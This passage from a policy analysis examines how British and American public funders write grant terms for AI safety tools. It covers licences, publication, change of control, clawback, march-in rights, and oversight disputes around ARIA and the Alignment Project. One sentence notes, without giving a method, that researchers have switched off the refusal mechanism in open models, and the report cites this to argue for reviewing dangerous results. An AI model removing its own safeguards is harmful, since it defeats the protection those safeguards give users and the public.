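ARIA's *Our approach to funding* (2024) gives the reasons. Antonia Jenkinson, ARIA's chief financial and operations officer, had seen disputes over intellectual property delay contracts for years or stop them. Some companies cannot accept a funder that owns the results or can claw back its money. ARIA also wants inventors to start companies, and investors prefer companies that own their technology.

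These are good reasons for a new battery that needs years of private investment, but weaker ones for a safety tool that is most useful when everyone has it. However, a broad public licence like AISI's may leave the funder with fewer companies to choose from, because a start-up whose only product is the inspection tool will struggle to attract investors if the government can give that tool away.

### Publishing papers and code

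Recipients can spend DSIT's grant on publishing their results, but the standard terms do not require them to publish anything. AISI said publication and commercial use would probably be decided case by case, and told applicants to check with their funder before releasing results. This leaves room for caution about dangerous findings, but nobody can tell from the standard agreement whether the public will see a funded tool.

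Of these ARIA agreements, only the basic research grant for enterprises requires recipients to publish or report publicly on their results, which they must do within 18 months of the end of funding (ARIA, 2024). They may delay to protect confidential information or intellectual property, or for another substantial reason if ARIA agrees in writing. The standard grant has no such deadline, presumably because ARIA expects academics to publish anyway.

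A company could satisfy the 18-month rule with a short summary and no code. It could also delay publication, without asking ARIA, to protect confidential information. For a software tool, a funder would do better to require the team to release the code, test data and instructions by a set date and under a named licence.

A permissive open-source licence lets a company build the tool into a private product and keep its improvements secret. A "copyleft" licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. This keeps more of the work public, but some companies refuse to use copyleft software. If the main aim is to get every developer to inspect its own models, a permissive licence is probably better.

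Open release of code is hard to undo. A later owner can stop publishing new versions, but people who already have the code can generally keep using and improving it. The easiest way to evade a release requirement is to publish code that barely works, so the funder should ask somebody outside the team to install it.

### Results that may be too dangerous to release

People could also use the inspection tool to cause harm. Researchers have used similar methods to find and switch off the part of an open model's processing that makes it refuse harmful requests.

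Neither DSIT's grant nor ARIA's standard grant includes a review designed for such results. ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) requires recipients to give notice before publishing, 30 days where practicable and never less than 48 hours, so that ARIA can suggest a patent application. ARIA could also use the time to raise safety concerns, but the clause gives it no power to stop the paper.

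A workable review clause might look like this:

1. The team and the funder agree in advance what counts as a worrying result, such as a method that makes it much easier to remove a model's safeguards.
2. If the team finds one, it tells a small panel of experts before showing anyone else.
3. The panel has 30 days to approve release, ask for a delay of up to six months, or limit access to vetted laboratories. It has to give its reasons in writing.
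4. If the panel misses its deadline, the team may publish.

The last step protects researchers from officials who are slow or want to suppress an embarrassing result. But some universities will turn down money that comes with any control over publication, and few experts can judge such results quickly.

A team could evade the review by describing a dangerous result as routine, because the team decides what to report. American biology funders tried to reduce this problem with a list. A 2014 federal policy required institutions to review seven types of experiment on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. A list makes the duty specific enough to write into a contract, but a list for AI is much harder to write because the most dangerous result may be something nobody has thought of.

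### Paying for results as they arrive

A funder has the most influence over a recipient before the last payment. DSIT reviews each project monthly and can change it with reasonable notice. This is useful in a field that moves quickly, but it makes planning harder for the recipient. ARIA needs the recipient's agreement to a change, though the recipient cannot refuse unreasonably.

Vague milestones are easy to evade. A team can meet "release version one" with software that crashes on every model except the one used in the demonstration. The funder of the inspection tool could instead hold back the last £100,000 until an independent team has installed the tool and reproduced one of its main results. The funder would have to pay for this check and set aside some staff time. A small non-profit might not be able to wait for the £100,000, so the funder could pay the earlier instalments in advance.

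### Limits on exclusive licences

A company may insist on an exclusive licence before it spends money turning a prototype into a product, and a university may welcome the income from it.

DSIT's terms do not forbid exclusive licences, but the department has its own licence, so the university cannot sell complete exclusivity. The department can also refuse to let the recipient accept other funding for the same project. It could therefore block a sponsor that wants first use of the results, although the sponsor could wait until the grant ends.

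ARIA's limits, by contrast, are meant to help academics start companies. ARIA requires universities to offer inventors the first chance to license their work on reasonable terms. A university that licenses its foreground IP to a spin-off may take no more than 10% of the shares in return, or else a capped royalty. These rules do not keep the tool available to anyone else.

For safety tools, a funder could allow exclusive licences only for a particular market. For example, one company might get the sole right to sell an inspection tool to banks, while researchers, regulators and developers testing their own models could still use it for free. The licence should end if the company fails to offer a product by an agreed date.

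A licence needs to state explicitly what would end it. Law360's *Universities May Want To Put NPE Clauses In IP Licenses* reports that Texas A&M University licensed a patent to a start-up that failed and then became a patent assertion entity, a business that makes money by demanding payment from alleged infringers. A US appeals court held that the licence was still in force.

A recipient could evade a ban on exclusive licences by selling the patent or copyright, or by setting a price that only one company will pay. To guard against such a sale, ARIA requires recipients to pass on their obligations to any buyer. It also requires them to follow the "spirit" of the intellectual property terms and not avoid those terms "by artificial means".

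### When the recipient gets a new owner

Under DSIT's agreement, a recipient must immediately report a change of control, meaning a merger, the sale of more than half its voting shares, or the sale of substantially all its assets. The department can stop paying, end the grant or demand its money back if the change would seriously damage the project or raise national security concerns, or if the new owner would be ineligible. ARIA has almost the same list of grounds, but cannot use them to recover the whole grant.

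These clauses protect the project more than the public. A buyer that plans to finish the tool and then keep it private might not trigger any of them. The clauses also expire too soon. DSIT's agreement lasts only for the funding period, so a company that sells itself a month after that period ends does not have to tell anyone. Either side can also end the agreement early with 30 working days' notice.

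A stronger clause would last for perhaps five years after the grant and have a definite consequence. For example, a buyer that stops offering the tool on the old terms would have to release the latest code. Founders and investors would dislike this because it might lower the sale price, so the funder might have to pay more or accept weaker applicants.

Buyers can avoid change-of-control clauses by hiring a company's staff instead of buying the company. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI company, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for a licence. Inflection remained a separate company. A funder could define a change of control to include the departure of most of the research team, but it cannot make the researchers stay.

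### Asking for the money back

Clawback is a good remedy for fraud but does little to make up for the loss of a useful tool. DSIT can demand all or part of its grant back for many reasons, including unsatisfactory progress and misleading information, but it must first give the recipient time to fix any problem that can be fixed. ARIA can reclaim the whole grant only for serious misconduct, such as bribery or fraud, or if a court or authority finds that the payment broke subsidy law.

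ARIA's narrower clause is more lenient toward honest teams whose research fails. The broader power may give DSIT more influence, but it could also lead researchers to choose projects with predictable results.

Neither version would deter a company with a very good offer. If a buyer will pay £30 million for the company on condition that the tool becomes private, the owners can repay a £1 million grant and still do extremely well. A funder could instead ask for a share of the sale price, but it has to limit that share because English courts will not enforce a penalty for breach that is out of all proportion to the funder's legitimate interest.

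The published DSIT agreement also needs proofreading. Several cross-references, including some in the repayment clauses, are to a nonexistent "paragraph 0", and the text still contains a drafter's query about whether the list of breaches needs changing. A court could probably work out what the department meant, but a recipient could try to use these errors to delay repayment.

### March-in rights: 45 years without use

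Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities, non-profits and companies can own the inventions they make with American federal money, but the government gets a licence for its own use. According to National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison*, recipients must report an invention within two months of the inventor disclosing it to their patent staff, decide within two years whether to keep ownership, and normally apply for a patent within a year after that.

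March-in rights are the Act's last resort. An agency can require the owner to license an invention to somebody else if:

- the owner is not taking effective steps to put it to practical use;
- the owner is not meeting health or safety needs;
- the owner is not meeting public uses that federal regulations require;
- the owner or its licensee has broken the rules on manufacturing in the United States.

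*Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a report by the US government's auditor, GAO, found that agencies had never exercised these rights. NIH, the medical research funder, has refused several requests to use them. In 2010, patients asked it to act over a shortage of Fabrazyme, a drug for a rare disease. NIH declined, partly because another manufacturer would have needed years of testing and approval before it could supply the drug.

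Many of the other requests were about high prices, which the Act does not list as a reason to march in. In December 2023 NIST, the standards agency, proposed that agencies could consider price. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in March 2026. It also cites an estimate that only about 18 of 883 drugs approved since 1985 are covered entirely by federally funded patents. Marching in on the other drugs would leave some of the necessary patents untouched.

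In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard that he planned to march in on its patents, the closest any agency has come to using this power. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) quotes his claim that Harvard had failed "to live up to its obligations to the American taxpayer". According to the American Institute of Physics, the alleged failures included late reporting and not putting inventions to use. GAO's finding six months later shows that the threat had not led to a forced licence by then.

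Techdirt's *Trump Threatens Bayh‑Dole March‑In To Punish Harvard* argues that the government was using the law against a university it disliked, after refusing to use it to lower drug prices or during the pandemic. Whether or not the complaint against Harvard has merit, a recipient has reason to fear a power whose use depends so much on who is in office.

March-in rights might still work as a threat. In 1997, NIH refused to march in over a device for treating cancer patients, but by then the patent's owners had agreed to let hospitals keep using it for the time being. Nobody can count the disputes that owners settled quietly to avoid a formal request. But the threat must weaken with each refusal, and an ordinary reporting deadline seems to have had more effect. National Law Review's *iEdison* mentions a public case in which a contractor transferred its patent to the government after breaking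 the reporting rules.

Companies can also keep the public from gaining rights over their best ideas. National Law Review advises companies with other sources of money to develop their key intellectual property independently before using government funding for other purposes. This is legal and sensible for the company, but it leaves the public with rights over only the less valuable work.

March-in rights would have a more basic flaw for the inspection tool, because they apply to patentable inventions and most of the tool's value would be in code, data and know-how. However, separate federal grant rules let the government use copyrighted work for federal purposes.

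ARIA deliberately chose not to have automatic step-in rights. Its standard grant says that recipients "should seek to exploit" results with commercial potential. If they decide not to, ARIA encourages them to discuss it, and they may ask ARIA to take over. The research contract is stricter, requiring a company to use all reasonable endeavours to exploit the results. If the company neither develops nor tries to sell its foreground IP within eight years, ARIA can demand ownership of it.

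This is a step-in right with an eight-year delay. That may suit a new material or a medical device, but it is far too long for AI, where ARIA's plan for TA2 went out of date in about 15 months. A company could probably also keep its rights by occasionally doing a little more research.

### Can a funder insist on fair prices?

In 1989, after complaints about the cost of an early AIDS drug, NIH added a clause to its research collaborations with companies and to its exclusive licences. The clause called for a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. There was no formula for a reasonable price, and NIH had little experience of setting one.

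NIH dropped the clause in 1995. Its director, Harold Varmus, said it had driven companies away from useful collaborations without enough benefit to the public. The number of new agreements then rose sharply, which opponents of price controls treat as proof that he was right. Critics attribute much of the rise to a new and simpler type of agreement, for sharing research materials, that NIH introduced at around the same time. The clause probably put some companies off, but these figures cannot show how many.

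ARIA's rule that British government bodies pay no more than any other customer is easier to check. Its research contract also gives these bodies a discount until they have saved a total of twice the project's cost, or £2 million for a £1 million project. Neither rule helps a foreign regulator or a small developer. A company can also comply with the first rule by charging everyone a high price, or evade it by hiding a favoured customer's better deal inside a larger contract.

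The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, included detailed conditions on matters such as price and data sharing in its first access policy, in 2017. Large vaccine companies objected, and in 2018 CEPI replaced it with a shorter policy that left most of the details to individual contracts. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, criticised this as a retreat.

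CEPI kept a particularly useful term, which it calls a public health licence, in many of its contracts. If a developer cannot or will not supply a vaccine, CEPI can ask somebody else to make it, using the project's results and any background IP required. AISI's licence has no equivalent for background IP.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, CEPI's contracts gave COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines between countries, priority access to some production. But rich countries had already bought much of the early supply, and India's export restrictions in 2021 delayed many of the doses COVAX expected. The contracts could not increase manufacturing capacity. An open software tool is easier to share than a vaccine, because anyone with the code can copy it at almost no cost.

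### A share of the revenue

ARIA's charge for foreign use of its research varies by agreement. Under the standard grant, a university that licenses its results to a foreign company must add 25% to its normal fee and pass the extra to ARIA, so a licence that would normally cost £100 costs £125.

Under the research contract, ARIA collects a royalty of 0.25% on the part of sales value that comes directly from the funded IP. The royalty ends after ten years, or sooner if the total reaches 20 times the project's cost. For a £1 million project that limit would be £20 million, but a company would need £8 billion of relevant sales to reach it. Relevant sales of £10 million would bring ARIA only £25,000.

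The royalty is also easier to avoid than the 25% fee. The standard grant treats a company as foreign if its ultimate parent has its headquarters abroad, but the royalty in the research contract depends on where the company is incorporated. An American buyer could apparently purchase a British company's shares, leave the technology in the British company and sell from there without paying the royalty. ARIA would have to rely on the requirement to follow the spirit of the terms.

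In the United States, Lutnick has proposed that the government take up to half the royalties from university patents on federally funded research. Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal*, think this could help universities by giving the government a reason to support enforcing their patents. Universities warn that the proposal would leave them less to reinvest and make commercial partnerships less attractive. Allen (2026), in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, rejects the wider idea of running federal research like a government venture fund.

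The bigger problem for safety research is that a tool earns no royalties if it is released freely, or if a developer buys it and uses it only in its own laboratory. An equity stake in the company gives the funder a share of the sale price, but it does not keep the tool available either.

### One tool, three recipients

Suppose the team finishes the inspection tool on time, and the trouble starts in year three, after the grant has ended. The terms would help to different degrees, depending on who received the money:

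| Term | Company is sold | Non-profit runs out of money | University grants an exclusive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release before the final payment | Keeps the existing version public | Lets others continue the work | Leaves less to make exclusive |
| Funder's licence, with a copy of the code | Strong, if it covers background IP | Strong, if somebody will maintain the tool | Strong, because it predates the exclusive licence |
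| Change-of-control clause | Strong, if it outlasts the grant | Little use | Little use |
| Limits on exclusive licences | Help only if they bind the buyer | Help if the tool is sold | Strong |
| Clawback | The owners can afford to pay | There is no money to recover | Could deter a breach |
| March-in or step-in right | Useful only if quick and if it covers code | Useful if there is a successor | Useful if the licensee does nothing |
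| Revenue share or equity | Returns money, not access | Returns nothing | Returns money, not access |

An American AI developer buys the company for £30 million and stops offering the tool to anyone else. AISI would normally have offered the company venture capital rather than a grant. If the company had signed DSIT's agreement instead, the change-of-control clause would have expired, but the licence would still be in force. DSIT could then give the code to other research projects, provided it had received a copy.

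Under its research contract, ARIA could not release the tool, and it might not receive any royalties if the developer used the tool only on its own models. A public funder with 5% of the company's shares would have received £1.5 million, more than the grant, but British regulators and other developers would still have lost access. The best protection would have been to publish the code before the final payment, backed by a duty on any buyer to keep the tool available for five years.

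The non-profit's donors have stopped funding it, its engineers have left, and its tool no longer works on the newest models. Nobody has behaved badly, and demanding the grant back would achieve nothing.

If a non-profit closes and its code is already open, another group can take it over. If the code is private, whoever winds up the non-profit may have to sell it to pay the creditors, and the highest bidder could be a company that wants to keep it private. DSIT's agreement lets it ask for a written plan to transfer the project when the grant ends. Somebody has to carry out that plan, so the funder could name a successor at the start and set aside perhaps £50,000 for the handover. The funder would also need to budget for maintenance, because no licence can ensure that the code is maintained.

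A foreign company offers the university £200,000 a year for exclusive rights to the tool. Under DSIT's terms, the university can accept, but the department keeps its earlier licence and can still share the tool with other projects, so a careful company would probably offer less.

Under ARIA's standard grant, the inventors get the first chance to negotiate. If they are not interested, the foreign company has to pay ARIA an extra £50,000 a year. British government bodies can buy the resulting product at the best price any customer gets, but everyone else depends on the company. A clause reserving free use for research and safety testing would protect far more people and still leave the commercial market to the company.

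Universities can negotiate such conditions when they have something a company badly wants. In 2020, the University of Oxford gave AstraZeneca exclusive rights to its Covid-19 vaccine, and AstraZeneca agreed to supply it without profit during the pandemic. A university with an unproven inspection tool and one interested buyer would have much less bargaining power, so it would help if the grant already included the condition.

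## Who checks that the public benefits, and who checks the funder?

Public funders are fairly good at checking that a recipient spent its grant on permitted costs, but much worse at finding out whether anyone outside the project benefited. This is partly because evidence of benefit takes years to arrive and partly because a funder that finds a failure has to admit to it. Funders also need outside scrutiny. ARIA received a lot of it in 2026, over its payments to American companies and its chair's new job at Anthropic.

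### What each kind of check can find

A funder paying a team to build a test for deception in AI models has six main ways to follow the work:

| Check | Public benefit it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Progress reports | Shared knowledge, if the report lists code and data | Careless work, because the team writes the report |
| Research sponsor (a specialist on the funder's staff who follows the project) | Restraint, and early signs of useful results | Faults in a project that the sponsor chose |
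| Cost audit | National gain, but only in the sense of where the money went | Whether the research was any good |
| Publication record | Shared knowledge | Results that the team kept back |
| Independent replication | Whether a result is sound enough to make AI systems safer | Whether any developer uses it |
| Later evaluation | Safer systems, fair access and national gain | Problems that the funder could have fixed during the award |

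Public benefit is hardest to observe when a team withholds a dangerous finding, because its publication record looks the same as that of a team that found nothing. A funder could ask teams to keep a confidential log of what they withheld and why, which a sponsor with the right clearance could read, but a team that wanted to hide a result would leave it out of the log.

Replication is expensive for a single project, but checking a sample of projects would take only a small share of a programme's budget. In AISI's Alignment Project, repeating one result from each of ten projects, at perhaps £50,000 a time, would cost £500,000, or less than 2% of the £27 million fund. If AISI picked the ten at random from all 60 projects after the work was finished, every team would face a one-in-six chance of a check. A company owner who stood to gain £40,000 by cutting a corner would then be better off doing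 the work properly, as long as getting caught cost more than £240,000. A small research group that depends on grants could easily lose that much in future funding, but a large AI developer would barely notice the loss.

A later evaluation will need a group to compare the winners with. AISI turned down 41 shortlisted applications to its Alignment Project. It could follow those teams and the winners for five years and compare what they released and who used it, much as Howell did with American energy companies. There are few teams and their projects vary a lot, so only a large difference would be convincing. The comparison would still be better evidence than success stories from the winners, but AISI would have to start collecting the data now.

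### Why a funder may be slow to enforce

Suppose a funder has paid £900,000 of a £1 million grant to build a tool when it learns that the university has promised a sponsor early access to the results, which the grant forbids. If the funder stops paying, it may never get the finished tool, it could face a legal dispute, and it will have to explain a failed project to ministers. If it does nothing, probably nobody will notice, because the other developers won't know that the sponsor got the tool before them.

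The small size of the field makes this worse, because only a few teams may be able to do the work and the funder will want them to apply again.

ARIA has more freedom to act than most funders. Its agreements contain a 60-day break clause that lets it end future payments, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). In March 2026 it still had to pay £370 million of the £514 million it had promised, so it could apply real pressure without trying to recover money already paid. It also treats stopping a project as good management, which makes stopping one less embarrassing.

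However, we can't tell from ARIA's past decisions how it would handle a breach. It cancelled TA2 because the research no longer seemed worth the money. It would be much harder to stop a team that was doing good research but had broken a promise about access.

In the same report, ARIA lists "portfolio management too passive" as a new strategic risk. Yet its internal auditors gave its programme monitoring their highest rating and asked for only one minor change. Both judgements could be correct, because auditors can confirm that reports arrive on time and that somebody reads them even if managers hesitate to act on bad news. ARIA has responded by introducing annual reviews of each programme.

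### The dispute over ARIA's American recipients

In spring 2026, the investigative site Democracy for Sale and the Guardian published an investigation of ARIA's awards. Amin and Wichers found that £52 million of about £400 million had gone to nine firms in the United States and three British arms of American firms. The parent companies had set up two of those arms very shortly before the arms won their awards, and the third on the same day.

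Amin and Wichers describe six of the twelve awards, worth about £43 million between them:

| Recipient | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar VC | £10.9 million | Fellowships for AI researchers |
| Rain Neuromorphics | Almost £9 million | Energy-efficient AI |
| Fifty Years | £7 million | Teaching scientists to start companies |
| Normal Computing | £6 million | Computing for AI |
| Venture Café | £5.4 million | Networking events for investors and entrepreneurs |
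| Motif Neurotech | £5 million | A wearable device for mental health |

None of these is AI safety research, but the dispute is about whether a public funder can show that its money helped the country, and a safety funder has to show that too.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, questioned how paying American investors and technology firms met ARIA's legal duty to benefit the UK. One company it funded, Rain, was reportedly looking for emergency finance in 2025 and may no longer be trading. ARIA has closed one of its two contracts with Rain. ETC Group (2026), which campaigns on the risks of new technologies, had already called ARIA's spending a "giveaway bonanza".

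The government defended ARIA in a written answer on 5 June, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan, a science minister, said that more than 80% of the funding went to UK-based teams. Money that went abroad came with conditions, such as opening a British operation or doing some of the work in Britain.

This answer doesn't contradict the investigation. £52 million is 13% of £400 million, so American firms could have received all of it while more than 80% of ARIA's money stayed with teams in Britain. ARIA reports that 14.6% of its awards by value in 2025–26 went to recipients in 16 countries outside the UK. The two sides also counted different things, since a British subsidiary of an American company presumably counts as a UK-based team in the government's figures, however recently it was formed.

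ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, faced the same criticism at a House of Lords committee on 8 September. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of ARIA's "activation partners" were American. ARIA pays these organisations to help turn research into companies and products. Fisher replied that they were world-class investors who had to set up in Britain and spend all the money there. She thought a young company's survival mattered more than where its investors came from.

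Drayson mainly worried that activation partners would later become "acquisition partners", helping foreign investors buy the best of ARIA's intellectual property. Fisher did not see this as a huge risk, and said that keeping companies in Britain was a job for the whole country, not only for ARIA.

ARIA can show some early activity. Fifty Years has supported 86 scientists and engineers, who have started 26 companies and raised over £7.5 million. Pillar's first 18 fellows released three open-source tools in four months. But these figures don't resolve Drayson's concern, because a company can start in Britain, raise money and then move to California.

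Some of the recipients' claims also need checking. Fifty Years told Amin and Wichers that it was spending over £5 million a year on pay for UK staff and had a British team of 12. If it was paying only those 12, they would earn more than £400,000 each on average. There may be a simple explanation, such as pay at the companies it supports, but a funder would have to ask before using the figure as evidence of public benefit.

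ARIA's conditions probably keep most of the work in Britain while the award lasts, but nobody yet knows where the profits will end up. For AI safety, where the work and profits go may not be the main concern. An American team that releases a free deception test would do more for British users than a British start-up that sells its test to a developer who stops sharing it.

### What outsiders can find out about ARIA

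The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to ask for official documents, doesn't apply to ARIA. The government that created ARIA exempted it to reduce its paperwork. In 2025, Democracy for Sale won a ruling that ARIA must still answer requests for environmental information. The ruling could help someone asking about an outdoor climate experiment but would rarely help with a question about AI safety.

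ARIA publishes the names of the organisations it funds, and Amin and Wichers worked from those records. ARIA (2026) also lists the contracts and grants over £25,000 that it has signed since April. So an outsider can learn who got the money, but not necessarily what they agreed to do for it. Even after the investigation, it was unclear how ARIA's royalty on foreign sales worked in practice.

British universities are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, while private companies and most charities aren't. A journalist who can't get a grant agreement from ARIA could ask the university that signed it, although the university may refuse to release commercial secrets or unfinished research. AISI is part of a government department, so the Act covers its own records too.

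ARIA also publishes a breakdown by type of recipient. Of the money it awarded in 2025–26, universities received 38.3%, non-profits 28.5%, companies 21.4%, public bodies 11.5% and individuals the small remainder. ARIA doesn't give the same breakdown for its AI safety work, on which it spent £14.6 million that year.

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits ARIA's accounts. He issues one opinion on whether the accounts give a true and fair view of ARIA's finances and another on "regularity", meaning whether ARIA spent the money on purposes Parliament intended and within its legal powers. For 2025–26 he gave a clean opinion on both and had no further observations.

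Neither opinion covers the quality of the research. If ARIA pays a company for genuine research costs and the company then collapses, the payment is still regular. The auditor would object if ARIA had paid for something outside its powers, but very little research falls outside them because Parliament explicitly allowed ARIA to fund work with a high risk of failure. The National Audit Office can investigate value for money separately, and that would address public benefit much more directly.

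### The chair who joined Anthropic

Matt Clifford, a technology investor and former adviser to the prime minister on AI, was ARIA's chair when he accepted a senior role at Anthropic. A letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026), to Onwurah's committee describes how the government dealt with it:

- On 31 July, officials learned that Clifford intended to take the job.
- In August, they agreed that he could stay as chair if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it.
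- On 2 September, the public heard about the job. Onwurah wrote to the government two days later.
- On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign, because he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work.

McDonald agreed that Clifford would remain until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For those two months, the department also barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic and required it to report back every fortnight on how the safeguards were working.

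Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes the committee's chair saying that "questions remain". *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that MPs wanted to know how the government had cleared the conflict. Fisher told the Lords that ARIA had played no part in that decision. The department had made it in private, and the public heard about the job more than a month after officials did.

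There is no evidence that Clifford steered any money towards Anthropic. But withdrawing from individual decisions resolves a conflict of interest only if the conflict is narrow. ARIA funds AI hardware, AI safety and AI systems that run their own experiments, and its board spent part of the year discussing how to use AI in research generally. A chair who withdrew from every decision that might benefit Anthropic would miss much of the job, and if he took part in those decisions, people could reasonably wonder about his motives.

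Barring everyone with links to the AI industry might make a board more independent but also easier for applicants to fool. ARIA's board also includes a venture capitalist and the chief AI officer of Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company. ARIA wants them because they understand technology and investment.

### AI companies' money in the Alignment Project

AI companies also help to fund the research itself. The Alignment Project lists 16 backers on its website. Six are public bodies or, in one case, a charity that distributes public money: AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, the Australian government's AI safety institute, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA. Six more are philanthropic funders or investors, including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The other four are technology companies:

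| Company | Published contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Computing credits worth up to £5 million |
| Microsoft | No figure |
| Anthropic | No figure |

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million fund, or enough for 12 projects of average size.

Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, but it is unclear whether OpenAI picked particular projects or just added to the total funding. This matters because a project funded by a company might not come with the British government's broad public licence.

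One argument for taking OpenAI's money is that the fund would have been a fifth smaller without it. It also seems fair that companies creating a risk should help pay to reduce it. And universities can receive industry money much more safely through a public programme than through the private sponsorship that Babina and colleagues studied, because AISI can choose the researchers and protect their right to publish.

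Critics can reply that AISI also tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic and relies on their cooperation to see those models before release. Taking their money for research gives it another reason to avoid upsetting them. That could influence its funding decisions even if neither company made an improper request. Suppose AISI can afford only one of two good proposals. The first would improve a training method that every developer could use, while the second would check whether developers' published safety claims are true. An official who hopes the companies will contribute again might prefer the first without saying why.

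The sums are tiny for the companies. OpenAI's contribution is less than 0.001% of its valuation, and in return its name appears beside those of several governments on a safety programme. A company might also use its contribution to argue that it needs less regulation, or cut its own safety research by the same amount.

I would not treat OpenAI's share as large enough to control the programme.

The government could replace OpenAI's £5.6 million if the company withdrew it, so the threat of withdrawal is weak. Access to unreleased models is harder to replace, and AISI would need it even if the companies gave no money.

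At least two of the Alignment Project's advisers have ties to other AI organisations. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won one of the project's grants. Zico Kolter has chaired OpenAI's safety and security committee, though the project's website gives only his university post. The advisers' stated role is to guide the programme's direction and research focus, so they may have had no say over individual awards. But the website doesn't explain what happens when an adviser's organisation applies. The field is small enough for this to come up often, and a short published rule would deal with most cases.

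### Which remedies would help?

Publishing more about each award would probably do the most good for the least money. For every project, a funder could publish:

- the recipient, its ultimate owner and the amount;
- which backer paid, and under whose terms;
- who may use the results;
- what the team had released by the end of the award, and whether anyone was still using it three years later.

This would have settled much of the argument about ARIA's American recipients, and it would show whether companies' money in the Alignment Project comes with different conditions. Some details would have to stay private, such as a dangerous result or a company's trade secrets, but a funder could still disclose that it had withheld something.

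A register of interests also costs little to keep, and ARIA already publishes one for its board, but a register only discloses conflicts. In Clifford's case, the officials who had to act knew about the job for weeks before the public did. A stricter rule could require chairs to step aside as soon as they accept a job with a company that the funder's decisions might affect, and require the department to publish its reasons for any exception. McDonald has asked officials to look at strengthening the department's procedures.

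An independent board can refuse a partnership that staff want, but its independence depends on who appoints its members. Ministers choose ARIA's chair and most of its outside directors, so the board is better placed to resist a company than to resist the government. For a programme with corporate backers, a separate selection panel may be more useful. The companies could pay into the fund without seeing or scoring the applications, and the panel's members would declare their interests before each round.

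Evaluators need stricter rules than advisers because others rely on their findings. Financial auditing offers a model. The National Audit Office, ARIA's auditor, must follow a published ethical standard and did no other paid work for ARIA during the year. A similar rule for AI safety would stop an evaluator from selling products to a developer whose models it tests, and its staff from owning shares in that developer.

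Such a rule would have significant drawbacks in a field with so few experts. Apollo Research both tests developers' models and sells monitoring tools, so it might have to turn down some customers. Researchers who have left a large developer often still own its shares, and they are among those best able to find faults in its models. A public funder could make the rule easier to accept by paying for the evaluations, so that evaluators did not need the developers' business. Evaluators would still need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, unless the law required the developer to grant it.
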